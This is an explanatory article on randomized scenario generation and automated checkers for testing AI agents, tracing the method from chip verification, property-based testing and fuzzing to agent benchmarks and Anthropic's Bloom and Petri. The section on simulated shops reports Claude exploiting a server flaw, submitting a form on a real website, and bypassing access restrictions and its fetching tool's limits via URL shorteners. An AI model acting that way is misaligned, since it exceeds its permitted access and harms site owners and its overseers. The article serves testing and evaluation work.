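# Randomized scenario generation with automated checkers for testing AI agents

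## How the method works and where it came from

Randomized scenario generation is a method of testing AI agents. One program generates many varied situations, the agent acts in each of them, and another program decides whether the agent behaved acceptably. An *agent* is a language model, or another learned policy, that acts over several steps through tools or controls, such as a shop assistant that can issue refunds or the controller of a robot arm. Engineers had tested computer chips and ordinary software this way for decades before anyone tried it on language models, and most of the method's vocabulary comes from that earlier work.

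A *scenario* is everything that the tester fixes before the agent starts: the task, the starting state of the environment, the tools, and the behaviour of any simulated people. The program or model that produces scenarios is the *generator*. A *run* is one execution of the agent in one scenario, and it leaves a *trace*, the ordered record of messages, tool calls, tool results and changes of state. The *checker* is whatever decides automatically whether the run was acceptable. (The testing literature calls it a *test oracle*.)

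### The refund agent

Take an online shop that lets a language model handle refunds by chat. Behind the agent sits a database of orders, with the amount paid for each, the customer who paid it, and any refund the shop has already made. The agent has three tools: one looks up an order, one verifies a customer's identity, and one pays a refund. It also has a written policy:

- Verify the customer's identity before any refund.
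- Never refund more than the customer paid.
- Refund an order at most once.
- Make exceptions for good reason.

A programmer can turn most of this into *properties*, statements that should hold in every valid scenario, such as "no order gets two refunds". The line about exceptions is hard to turn into a property. It is deliberately vague about what counts as a good reason and which of the other rules a good reason can override.

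The set-up resembles the retail half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,000 invented orders, fifteen tools, a written policy and a language model playing the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but would settle for either the return or the exchanges, whichever saves more money. The customer is also sad, in debt and very brief. Mistakes with money are realistic to test for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on airline tasks from the same benchmark and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

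### The test loop

One pass through the loop might go like this.

1. The generator draws a scenario from a *random seed*, the number that fixes its random choices, so that the same seed gives the same scenario again. Seed 4127 produces a $60 order that the shop refunded last week, and an impatient customer who insists that the money never arrived.
2. The agent runs. A *simulated user*, which is a language model or script that plays the customer, opens the chat. The agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order and pays $60.
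3. The checker compares the trace with the properties. The order now has two refunds, so the run fails.
4. The test program records *coverage*, a measure of which parts of a declared space of situations or behaviours the runs have exercised. One cell of that space is a *coverage bucket*. This run adds one to the bucket "impatient customer and order already refunded".
5. The generator draws again. If no run has yet combined a failed identity check with an order already refunded, the tester can add a *constraint*, a condition that a scenario must meet to be valid or of interest, and the next draw lands in the empty bucket.

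If the bank really had returned the first payment, a manager might defend the second refund as a justified exception. The checker would then have raised a *false alarm*, meaning that it marked a run as a failure even though the agent behaved acceptably.

In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) built the same loop around a robot that hands an object to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is holding the object, has a hand close to it and is looking at it. The generator combined random human actions, many of which broke the expected order of the handover, and this produced behaviour that the written requirements did not cover. The researchers then added constraints to get sequences in which the person cooperated. A component they call the driver turned each abstract test into simulated movements and signals, while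 monitors attached to the robot's code checked for violations.

They also warn against treating every failure or empty bucket as a reason to generate more tests. The system may have a bug, but it's also possible that the stated requirement is wrong or that the test program can't produce the situation, in which case somebody has to fix the requirement or the test program.

### What a fixed list misses

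The usual alternative is a fixed list of cases. The retail half of τ-bench has 115. Suppose that a refund agent pays out wrongly in one conversation out of 10,000, and that the 115 cases are a fair sample of its conversations. The chance that the list shows the failure even once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{115} \approx 1.1\%.$$

A shop with 20,000 conversations a day would see the same failure about twice a day. The gap between the number of queries in testing and in use is far wider for general-purpose models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process daily.

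Repeating the list can reveal only failures that occur in those 115 situations. If the agent fails when a customer has paid with two cards, has already had a refund and writes from a new address, repeating the list will never reveal the failure unless one of its cases combines all three features. A generator that gives each feature an independent one-in-ten chance produces the combination about once in 1,000 scenarios, so 3,000 scenarios have about a 95% chance of including it.

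An advantage of a fixed list is that people can check each scenario carefully. Yao and colleagues deliberately traded quantity for quality. They rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final state of the database could be right, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. Thousands of generated scenarios cannot each get that attention. But published cases stay the same while real systems change, and an agent with web access may find the answers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generated, adjustable benchmarks over fixed test sets for both reasons. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) says that evaluation of language models has been moving the same way, from isolated failures towards behaviour across whole populations of inputs.

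### Where the method came from

**Chips.** In 1992, in Israel, Yoav Hollander developed *e*, a language for testing chip designs that has all the parts of the loop. The tester declares the fields of an input, such as the address and length of a data packet, and the software fills them with random values, solving all the constraints together. Assertions check the design's behavior; for example, one might require event *b* to follow event *a* on the next clock cycle. Functional coverage counts how often the tests have reached each value, or combination of values, that the tester has declared interesting. Hollander's company, later named Verisity, released the product in 1996. Cadence, which later bought Verisity, describes the daily routine as running random tests, reading the coverage reports periodically, and adding constraints that extend the tests to areas they have missed. Hollander (2025),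 who led the work that made *e* an IEEE standard, has since tried to connect these ideas with the safety of advanced AI.

The method also needs to steer random inputs toward likely bugs. Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016), from the blog of a later Hollander company, uses the example of an arithmetic unit that takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for add, subtract, multiply or divide. The unit has 2⁶⁶ possible inputs, about 7 × 10¹⁹, but the tester has only one million runs. If the operands are uniformly random, the chance that zero appears at all in those runs is about one in 2,000, yet zero is an obvious place to look for a bug, especially in division. So the tester sets up buckets (zero, the largest integer, small negative numbers and so on), combines each with the four operations, and assigns a share of the runs to each combination. Each run draws a new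 number from its bucket, because testing one value rarely exposes all the bugs nearby.

Constrained-random testing still takes manual work, though. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) still includes it among the baselines for newer methods built on language models, and lists what engineers have to write for it: constraints, monitors, coverage models, and scoreboards that compare actual results with expected ones.

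**Property-based testing.** Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, brought random testing to everyday programming with a tool of about 300 lines for the language Haskell. The programmer writes no individual cases, only properties. This one concerns the function that reverses a list:

```haskell
prop_RevApp :: [Int] -> [Int] -> Bool
prop_RevApp xs ys =
  reverse (xs ++ ys) == reverse ys ++ reverse xs
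```

The sign `++` joins two lists, so the property is that reversing a joined list gives the same result as reversing each part and joining them in the opposite order. QuickCheck tries 100 random pairs of lists and reports either success or a counterexample. If the programmer mistakenly writes `reverse xs ++ reverse ys` on the right, QuickCheck may report the counterexample `[2]` and `[-2,1]` after a single test. The left side gives `[1,-2,2]` and the right side gives `[2,1,-2]`. The programmer doesn't have to work out the correct reversal of any list beforehand, which makes properties especially useful when a generator produces thousands of cases. Reid, in notes on *QuickCheck*, counted reimplementations for around 40 languages.

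Claessen and Hughes also found that discarding invalid random inputs can skew tests towards trivial cases. They tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, and had the tool discard random lists that were not in order. All 100 tests passed, but 81 of them used a list with one element or none, because such lists are always in order and longer ones seldom are. A faulty function could have passed most of the tests. They fixed the problem with a generator that builds ordered lists directly. Someone testing an AI agent who draws random refund requests and discards the invalid ones risks the same skew.

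The two traditions disagree on the best mix of tests. Claessen and Hughes hold that random testing works best when the test data follow the distribution of actual data. Foretellix says the expected distribution and a uniform one are equally bad for finding bugs, and recommends concentrating runs where the tester suspects trouble. For agents, the mix of situations in real use is the *deployment distribution*, and whether tests should follow it depends largely on what the tester wants to know. Concentrated tests find more failures per run, but their failure rate doesn't estimate how often the agent fails with real customers. Both tools let the tester set the distribution. Claessen and Hughes made this choice because the author of a reusable function cannot know what data its future users will give it.

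Randomized scenario testing, in which the agent is under test, is different from the similarly named practice of using agents to write property-based tests for ordinary software. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes one system for the latter, Agentic-PBT, in which a coding agent reads a Python module, infers properties from the code and its documentation, then writes and runs the tests. Its developers ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules and got 984 reports of likely bugs. They judged 28 of a sample of 50 to be real.

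**Fuzzing** is testing with many automatically varied inputs, often using feedback from earlier runs to choose the next ones. It began when Miller, Fredriksen or So was working over a telephone line during a storm, and noise on the line kept inserting stray characters into his commands. The three researchers were surprised that the noise crashed standard programs. They wrote a program, `fuzz`, that emits streams of random characters, with an option to set the seed so that a test can be repeated. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989) reports the results of feeding this output to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On each of the six versions that they tested widely, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung.

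The checker in that study failed a program only if it crashed or looped forever, so wrong output still passed. This made the testing easy, but a similar check would miss a refund agent that pays the wrong customer without crashing or hanging. Later fuzzers kept the simple checks and improved the choice of inputs. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes how they monitor the program's response to each input and use it to generate better inputs in the next cycle.

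**Generated game levels.** The last source is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what works. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates every level. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents with few training levels did much better on those than on new levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In another experiment, agents trained on a single fixed sequence of levels. In most games they became competent at the first several, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An agent can therefore score well on familiar scenarios by memorizing them, and a generator gives the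 tester a ready supply of unfamiliar ones.

### What changes with a language-model agent

A seed reproduces the whole test in a chip simulation, but only the scenario when testing a language-model agent. The run can still end differently, partly because these models normally choose each word by a weighted random draw. Rabanser and colleagues turned that randomness off where the model allowed it, by setting the "temperature" to zero, and ran every task five times. Outcomes still varied from run to run for all 15 models, the newest from mid-2026. Tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, which depend on how busy the server is, can change the course of a conversation.

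An older result shows that an agent's success depends partly on the scenario and partly on luck. Yao and colleagues measured the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single retail runs and had about a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task. If the chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02). The tasks must therefore have differed a good deal in difficulty, and the model must have nearly always passed some of them. A tester therefore needs many scenarios, and several runs of at least some of them.

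The input is also open-ended text, so a generator can't sample it uniformly the way it can sample the 66 input bits of an arithmetic unit. Wording matters too. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, most models coped well, but paraphrasing the instructions did more damage to many of them. Generators for agents therefore often use a language model to write the scenarios. For *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote customer-support scenarios, each with a user goal, a starting state, a target state and success criteria, and paired them with efficient, frustrated or vague customers. Of the 1,800 candidates, the researchers kept 500 in which GPT-5.5 could produce a successful conversation. This filter removes broken scenarios, but it probably also removes some hard ones, which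 are the most useful for finding failures.

Testing agents is also expensive. A Procgen game runs thousands of steps per second on one processor core, while a refund conversation needs a call to a large model for nearly every step, and more calls for the simulated customer. If a conversation cost 20 cents, the million runs that Foretellix allowed for its arithmetic unit would cost $200,000. Blind random testing is hard to justify at that price, so the choice of the next scenario matters more for agents than it did for UNIX utilities.

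Finally, part of the specification is prose. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) observes that an agent may give different but equally acceptable answers to the same request, so a checker has to allow legitimate variation and still catch real failures. It also finds no widely accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough. For the refund agent, a few lines of code can check that no refund exceeds the payment, but they can't determine whether a customer's bereavement was a good reason to bend a rule. The tester can give that question to a *judge*, a language model used as a checker, though the judge can also make errors. Another option is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the outcomes of two or more related runs should compare, which works even when nobody knows the right outcome of any of them. For example, if one customer gets an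 exception for a bereavement, another with the same order and story should get it too, whether or not she writes politely.

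## Generating scenarios from constraints and programs

A scenario has to make sense to be a useful test. If a generator draws every field of an order independently, it will produce parcels that arrived before anyone ordered them and refunds larger than the payment, and the tester learns little from how the agent handles them. A language model can generate plausible scenarios from a description, while ordinary code can guarantee that scenarios obey stated constraints and can often also compute the correct outcome.

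### Rejection sampling

The simplest method is *rejection sampling*. The generator draws a scenario at random, checks it against the constraints, and discards it unless it meets them all. Suppose a tester wants an order that was placed last month, was paid for with a gift card, and came from a customer who had an earlier refund. If each condition holds independently one time in ten, the generator needs an average of 1,000 draws for each usable scenario, and with six such conditions it would need a million.

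This matters only if draws are expensive. Ordinary code can make 1,000 draws in a few milliseconds, at a negligible cost compared with the 20 cents for a conversation. If a language model writes each draft for one cent, 1,000 drafts per usable scenario cost $10.

Rejection preserves the survivors' relative frequencies from the original draw, so the tester knows exactly what distribution the tests follow. Preserving those frequencies can also be a drawback, as it was for Claessen and Hughes, whose lists were mostly trivial.

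### Constraint solvers and the bias in their answers

A *constraint solver* avoids the waste. It sets one variable, uses all the constraints together to work out what this implies for the others, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval once a customer's refunds pass $500 in a month, and the tester wants customers with four refunds that add up to exactly $500. Random amounts would almost never add up to $500, but a solver immediately finds amounts that do.

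A constraint solver may find the same sort of answer every time, such as three refunds of one cent and one of $499.97. *NOVA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the solvers used in chip testing still tend to produce similar solutions on successive calls. Engineers compensate by setting distributions by hand, through trial and error, and have to start again for each new design. NOVA instead attaches an adjustable probability to each yes-or-no decision inside the solver. By tuning those probabilities automatically and choosing better which tests to run, it reached a given level of coverage up to 2.82 times faster.

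*Constrained sampling* is the problem of drawing at random from all the solutions to a set of constraints, either with equal probability or according to chosen weights. Meel (2017), in *Constrained Counting and Sampling*, gives the case for equal probability in chip testing: nobody knows in advance where the bugs are, so any valid input is as likely to expose one as any other. Exact uniformity is expensive, and a sampler can settle for near-uniformity. If there are $N$ valid scenarios and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$, the probability of drawing each scenario $y$ must satisfy

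$$\frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)N} \;\le\; \Pr(y) \;\le\; \frac{1+\varepsilon}{N}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, for example, each scenario is between half and twice as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform sampling.

Meel's sampler, UniGen, does this by cutting the set of solutions into small random cells. Each scenario is written as a string of bits. The algorithm picks a random subset of the bit positions and requires the number of ones in them to be even or odd, again chosen at random. About half of the scenarios satisfy each such constraint, so 15 constraints reduce a million valid scenarios to about 30. The solver can list that many, and the algorithm picks one at random. UniGen can handle problems with up to a million variables. Meel found that the methods in industrial use either scaled poorly or did not guarantee uniformity.

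But the usefulness of a uniform draw depends on the list it draws from. Suppose that an order is either still in the post or was delivered on one of the last 400 days. That makes 401 valid scenarios, and a uniform sampler picks the undelivered order once in 401 draws on average. A generator that first flips a coin for "delivered or not" picks it half the time. The tester probably wants neither and should choose the weights deliberately, such as 20% undelivered orders, 50% orders near the end of the refund period, and 30% everything else. Meel's argument for uniformity assumes total ignorance of where the bugs are, but a tester who has read the refund policy has some idea of where to look.

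### A generator for the refund agent

Few tests of agents need a sampler as strong as UniGen. If the fields depend on each other in one direction only, the code can draw them in order and make each one fit those before it. Give the shop one more rule, that refunds close 30 days after delivery. A small generator in the language Python could then look like this:

```python
import random
from datetime import date, timedelta

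TODAY = date(2026, 12, 1)

def make_scenario(seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    owner, other = rng.sample(["Ana", "Ben", "Chloe", "Dev"], 2)

    days = rng.choice([1, 29, 30, 31, 32, rng.randint(33, 400)])
    paid = rng.randint(500, 20_000)          # in cents
    refunded = rng.choice([0, 0, paid])      # one order in three

    order = {"id": rng.randint(10_000, 99_999),
             "customer": owner,
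             "paid": paid,
             "refunded": refunded,
             "delivered": TODAY - timedelta(days=days)}

    writer = rng.choice([owner, owner, owner, other])
    amount = rng.choice([paid, paid + 1, paid // 2])
    request = (f"I'm {writer}. Please refund "
               f"${amount / 100:.2f} on order {order['id']}.")

    allowed = (writer == owner and refunded == 0
               and days <= 30 and amount <= paid)
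    return order, writer, request, allowed
```

The code never has to discard anything it generates. It picks an amount for the earlier refund that is no larger than the payment, and it writes the request last, so the order number in the request always exists.

The dates cluster around the policy's limit. Day 30 or day 31 comes up in one scenario in three, compared with one in 200 if the generator drew the delivery day evenly from the last 400 days. An agent that miscounts by a day, or counts from the order date instead of the delivery date, will soon fail a scenario. The amounts also cluster around their limit, with one request in three a single cent too high.

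The last variable, `allowed`, records whether the ordinary rules permit the refund. They permit it in 3 out of every 18 scenarios. In another 7, exactly one rule forbids it, and these scenarios are probably the most informative, because a wrong payment shows which rule the agent missed. The code has no field for "good reason", so it can't determine whether one of the policy's exceptions applies.

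### Why the shop is simulated

So far the generator has produced a record and a message. The agent also needs tools that act on the record. If the tester connected the agent to the shop's real systems, each wrong refund found in testing would cost the shop real money.

Real websites bring the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past the limits of its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it has since cut live web access for its internal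 evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Randomized testing would increase the risk of testing an agent on a live system, because it runs the agent thousands of times and looks for situations in which the agent misbehaves. A simulation also gives the tester control that a live system rarely offers. For example, a program can create an order that the shop refunded last week, run the agent, and restore the original state before the next run.

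### RandomWorld: tool calls first, instruction last

Writing a simulated shop by hand takes time, and the result tests an agent in only that shop. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) presents RandomWorld, a program that generates both the tools and the tasks. It generates the tool calls first, and then a language model writes a request that those calls answer.

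1. **Types.** The researchers defined 73 basic types of data, such as month names, prices and film titles, and arranged them in a hierarchy. An actor's name is a kind of person's name, which is a kind of text. Each type has a small function that produces random examples and another that recognizes whether a value belongs to the type.
2. **Tools.** The program draws some input and output types. A language model invents a name and description for a tool that would turn one into the other, then rates the description for realism from 1 to 5. The program discards anything below 4, which removed about 89% of the candidates.
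3. **Calls.** The program chooses what the user will supply, say two ordinal numbers. It picks a tool that accepts one of the types at hand, adds the tool's output type to the collection, and repeats until the chain is long enough. In the paper's example, one tool turns "second" or "fifth" into an item in a shopping cart, another finds an item's lowest price, and a third adds two prices.
4. **Trimming.** Some calls may contribute nothing to the final result. The program deletes them and draws replacements until every call feeds the last one, directly or through others.
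5. **Values.** Only now does the program fill in actual data. It stores every input with its output, so that the same call always returns the same answer. The output of the last call is the goal.
6. **Instruction.** A language model receives the finished graph of calls, with symbols in place of the tools' outputs so that it can't give the answer away. It writes the request that the graph answers: how much would the second and fifth most recent items in my cart cost together, at the lowest available price?
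7. **Check.** A language model tries to reach the goal from the instruction. If it fails, the program discards the environment.

About 60% of candidate environments survived. The researchers made 12,000 for training, and the whole process cost roughly $150 in fees for GPT-4o.

The correct answer is set before the question is written, so nobody has to solve the task to grade it. The agent may also take any route, since the checker compares only the final value with the goal. However, the method suits questions better than actions, because RandomWorld's tools return stored values and share no database. If the agent paid a refund and then looked up the order again, the lookup would return the original record without the refund, so a tester could hardly check for double refunds.

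### Environments written by language models

Two later systems give the tools a shared state to act on. In both, a language model writes the environment as a program, and from then on ordinary code determines what each tool does. (The alternative is to have a language model play the environment and make up each tool's reply, which costs a model call per step and can produce contradictory answers.)

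*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang et al., 2026) starts from existing collections of tasks for language models and has a model infer what kind of system each task belongs to. For each system, the model plans the data, rules and tools, and writes them as a Python program. It then invents a starting state before writing a task based on that state, because an agent can't, for example, cancel an order that isn't in the database. Song and colleagues also considered deriving tasks from sequences of tool calls, but found that this often gives poor tasks. Finally, the model breaks the task into a checklist and writes one function per item to test the final state.

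*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks first and uses them as the requirements for the software. Its Agent World Model starts from the names of 100 popular websites. A language model expands these into 1,000 application descriptions and writes ten tasks for each. It then designs a database to support the tasks, fills it with sample records, and writes the tools and the code that compares the database before and after the agent's run. The process cost about $57 per 100 environments.

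EnvScaler tests each environment by having one language model send 100 calls to its tools, including deliberately bad ones, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another model reads the tool's source code, the reply and the change in state, and decides whether the tool behaved correctly. EnvScaler discards environments whose tools behave correctly on fewer than 85 of the 100 calls. Agent World Model instead runs each piece of generated code and, if it crashes, returns the error message to the language model for another attempt, up to five times. This catches crashes but can miss tools that run without errors and do the wrong thing.

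Wang and colleagues later had two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for bugs in 100 environments from each system. The ranges in the last two rows below show the two models' separate estimates.

| | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 191 | 1,000 |
| Tasks | about 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Tools per environment | 18.6 | 35.1 |
| Lines of code per environment | 662 | 1,985 |
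| Environments with a bug | 83–88% | 74–83% |
| Tasks blocked by a bug | 47–57% | 11.5–14% |

The developers of one system ran this comparison using language models as judges, so the gap between the two columns deserves some caution. The high rate of bugs in both is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues inspected their own environments by hand and traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. Randomized tests are particularly likely to produce such inputs.

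### From training to testing

All three systems are mainly for training agents. Much of what they provide can be used unchanged for testing, including environments that start from a known state, reset with little overhead, run in parallel and come with code that checks the result. But testing allows less error than training does.

About 4% of the training runs in Agent World Model ended in an environment error. A learning algorithm can average over that much noise, but at that error rate, a tester looking for a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would have to sort through about 400 broken runs for each real failure. A generator for testing therefore needs fewer environments and much more care with each one.

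Testers should also avoid the partial credit used in training. EnvScaler scores a run by the share of its checks that pass, which gives a learning agent some reward for getting close. In a test, an agent that passed four checks out of five but failed the one against double refunds would score 80%, even though the shop had refunded the customer twice.

### Composed tasks and changing environments

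With a hand-built environment, the tester can still generate the tasks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended the benchmark of Yao and colleagues with a telephone company whose customers have trouble with their phones. They composed its tasks from small parts. Each part has three kinds of function:

- An initialization function creates the problem, for example by switching on airplane mode.
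- A solution function names the tool call that fixes it, such as switching airplane mode off.
- An assertion function tests the result, for example that the phone has service again.

The program groups mutually exclusive problems together and takes at most one from each group. Fifteen groups gave 2,285 valid tasks, from which the researchers selected a balanced set of 114. To prove that each task has a solution, the program creates the problems, applies the solution functions and confirms that every assertion holds. It also confirms that the task stays unsolved until the last solution function has run, so every part of the task is needed.

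A refund task could work the same way. One part might charge a customer twice, with a refund of the extra charge as the solution, and another might attach the order to an old address. The tester can make the task harder by adding parts.

AndroidWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate apps on an Android phone. Each task is a template with blanks, such as the name and number of a new contact. A program fills the blanks at random, prepares the phone to match, and inspects the phone's state afterwards.

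Longer tasks tend to be harder, though how much harder depends on the model. Wang and colleagues grouped the τ²-bench tasks by the number of actions required. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 33% of the tasks in the simplest group and 21% in the hardest. On the researchers' own generated tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of those needing one to three tool calls, 63% of those needing seven to ten, and 31% of those needing eleven or more. Part of that last drop may come from the test itself, because the agent was limited to 20 steps and the longest tasks took nearly 18 on average. Longer tasks also use more tools, so the agent has more chances to run into a bug.

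Who operates the tools can matter as much as the length of the task. Barres and colleagues ran the telephone tasks both with the agent operating every tool itself and with the agent talking a simulated customer through some of the steps. Models from mid-2025 succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide the customer.

A generator can also vary the environment while keeping it recognizably the same business. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ProEvolve, which represents an online shop as a graph. The nodes are pieces of data, such as a customer or order number, and the edges are relations between them or tools that lead from one to another. ProEvolve can edit the graph to add a feature, such as a wishlist. It can add a shortcut, such as a single call that finds every product a customer has bought, which previously took several calls.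 It can also remove something, such as the address book, so that the agent has to ask customers where they live. A language model then rewrites the code to match each new graph.

The researchers started with one shop that had 51 tools and produced 200 versions of it and 3,000 tasks. The generated code passed 91% of its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. They reviewed 54 failed tests by hand and found that faults in the tests themselves caused 39 of the failures. The other 15 failures did not affect normal use of the tools.

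They then tested five models on one sequence of four versions of the shop. GPT-5 satisfied 56% of the simulated customers' successive requests in the original shop, 65% after the added feature, 77% after the shortcuts and 45% after the removal. DeepSeek-V3.2 declined slowly throughout, from 53% to 46%. All five models did worse after the removal than just before it. But each version had only 15 tasks, and the generator wrote new ones for every version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the changed tools from that of the changed tasks. Keeping the customers' requests the same across versions, wherever they still make sense, would help show whether an update to the shop broke the agent.

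### How generated scenarios go wrong

**Some tasks have no solution.** When Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, each model never solved 24% to 28% of the tasks. They take this as evidence that the tasks are hard. Some surely are, but the bug search suggests that more than a tenth of the tasks may be impossible.

Discarding every task that a model fails to solve can also remove hard tasks, as Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge for RandomWorld. To reduce this risk, they showed the checking model only the tools that the task required, in the right order, and never made it log in. If the model still failed, the program could not distinguish a vague instruction from a difficult task. τ²-bench avoids this problem by using ordinary code to replay stored solutions, so the check doesn't depend on a model's ability. However, a person has to write each part with its solution.

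**Generated worlds have regularities that the real one lacks.** In RandomWorld, the price function draws a number between 1 and 5,000, so a pack of chewing gum may well cost $3,000. An agent that stops to question such a price would do worse in the test, even though the same habit would help it in a real shop.

Agents can also become good at the generator's kind of task in particular, so a high score on generated scenarios, even unfamiliar ones, may not carry over to tasks from another source. Sullivan and colleagues trained a Llama model on example solutions from RandomWorld, and its score on new environments with tools it had never seen rose from 48% to 86%. But its score on the easy questions of ToolQA, a separate benchmark of questions that require tools, fell from 24% to 9%. The same training improved a Qwen model on both.

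Generated scenarios vary only in the ways the programmer allowed for. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions across their 1,000 environments, and the range of topics kept growing as they added more. But every task begins after the customer has logged in, and refusal is never the right response. For a refund agent, these tasks would not test identity checks or requests it should refuse.

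The small generator above also has gaps. All its customers write the same two sentences, none has paid with two cards, and no order is partly refunded. Suppose the shop has already returned $20 of a $60 payment, and the agent overlooks partial refunds and refunds the full $60. No seed will reveal this mistake, because the code sets `refunded` to either zero or the whole payment.

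## Scenarios written and acted out by language models

A language model can suggest situations that a programmer didn't think of. If a tester asks it for fifty awkward refund requests, it will probably include partial refunds, but also a widow returning her husband's last order and a customer who paid with another shop's voucher. The model can then play the customer and make up each tool's reply while the agent works, so nobody has to program a shop. But the shop's records then exist only in the text of the conversation, so there is no database to inspect when the run ends.

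### Bloom's four stages

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows one behaviour named by the tester, such as "pays a refund that the policy forbids when the customer sounds desperate". The tester writes a configuration file that describes the behaviour, includes any example conversations, and specifies which models to use for each job. Bloom then works in four stages.

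1. **Understanding.** A language model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it might come about and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account, which keeps them on topic and makes them less likely to refuse the work.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Each one describes the situation, the user, the environment and the tested model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that it receives before the conversation. One scenario might involve a father who needs money for medicine and whose order arrived 45 days ago.
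3. **Rollout.** A model writes the system prompt and the opening message, then plays both the user and the tools. When the agent looks up the father's order, this model invents the record on the spot. The run ends when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each trace from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. Another model then writes a report on the whole set of runs.

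The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of runs that score at least 7. Because the ideation stage picks tempting situations and the simulated customer keeps pushing, the rate is mainly useful for comparing models under the same pressure. Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 runs for each combination of model and behaviour.

A *diversity* setting controls what fraction of the scenarios are separate ideas. With 50 runs and a diversity of 0.2, the ideation model writes ten base scenarios and four variations of each. The variations help show whether small changes to a story affect the outcome, but they also make the elicitation rate easier to misread. A rate of 20% could mean that the agent fails occasionally in every story, or that it always fails in two of the ten.

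Bloom's developers call the configuration file a "seed", but unlike with a random seed, two sets of runs from the same file can contain different scenarios. The simulated customer also adapts to whatever the agent says.

### Checking Bloom's measurements

Nobody knows the true rate of most of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could detect differences they had created. They used system prompts to give Claude models particular quirks, such as forming emotional bonds with users, and hid these prompts from the models running the test. They then compared 50 runs of each altered model with 50 of the ordinary one. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read those conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The result is encouraging, but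 a quirk created by a system prompt is probably much easier to detect than a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations.

The researchers also scored 40 traces by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores (1 would mean identical rankings), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus and the humans agreed most consistently on very low and very high scores, which helps when the result depends on a threshold. With only 40 traces, however, the plausible range for Opus's correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, which probably gave both models an advantage.

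Test results can depend on which models write and act out the scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios and replaced only the model that acted them out, the measured gap between altered and ordinary models was sometimes much smaller. One altered model was meant to grow peppier during a conversation. It scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 was the actor, compared with about six points with the other actors. When models wrote questions for a test of political bias, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. A shop that wants to know whether its agent has improved since last month should therefore keep the same writer, actor and judge models.

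### Petri explores, Bloom measures

Two months before Bloom, Anthropic had released Petri, which is better suited to finding behaviours that the tester hasn't thought of. The tester writes a short instruction, and a model called the *auditor* plays the user and simulates the tools. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user who is entering a manic episode without realizing it, and tries to get the tested model to support destructive plans. If the model declines, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge then scores the result for many kinds of misbehaviour.

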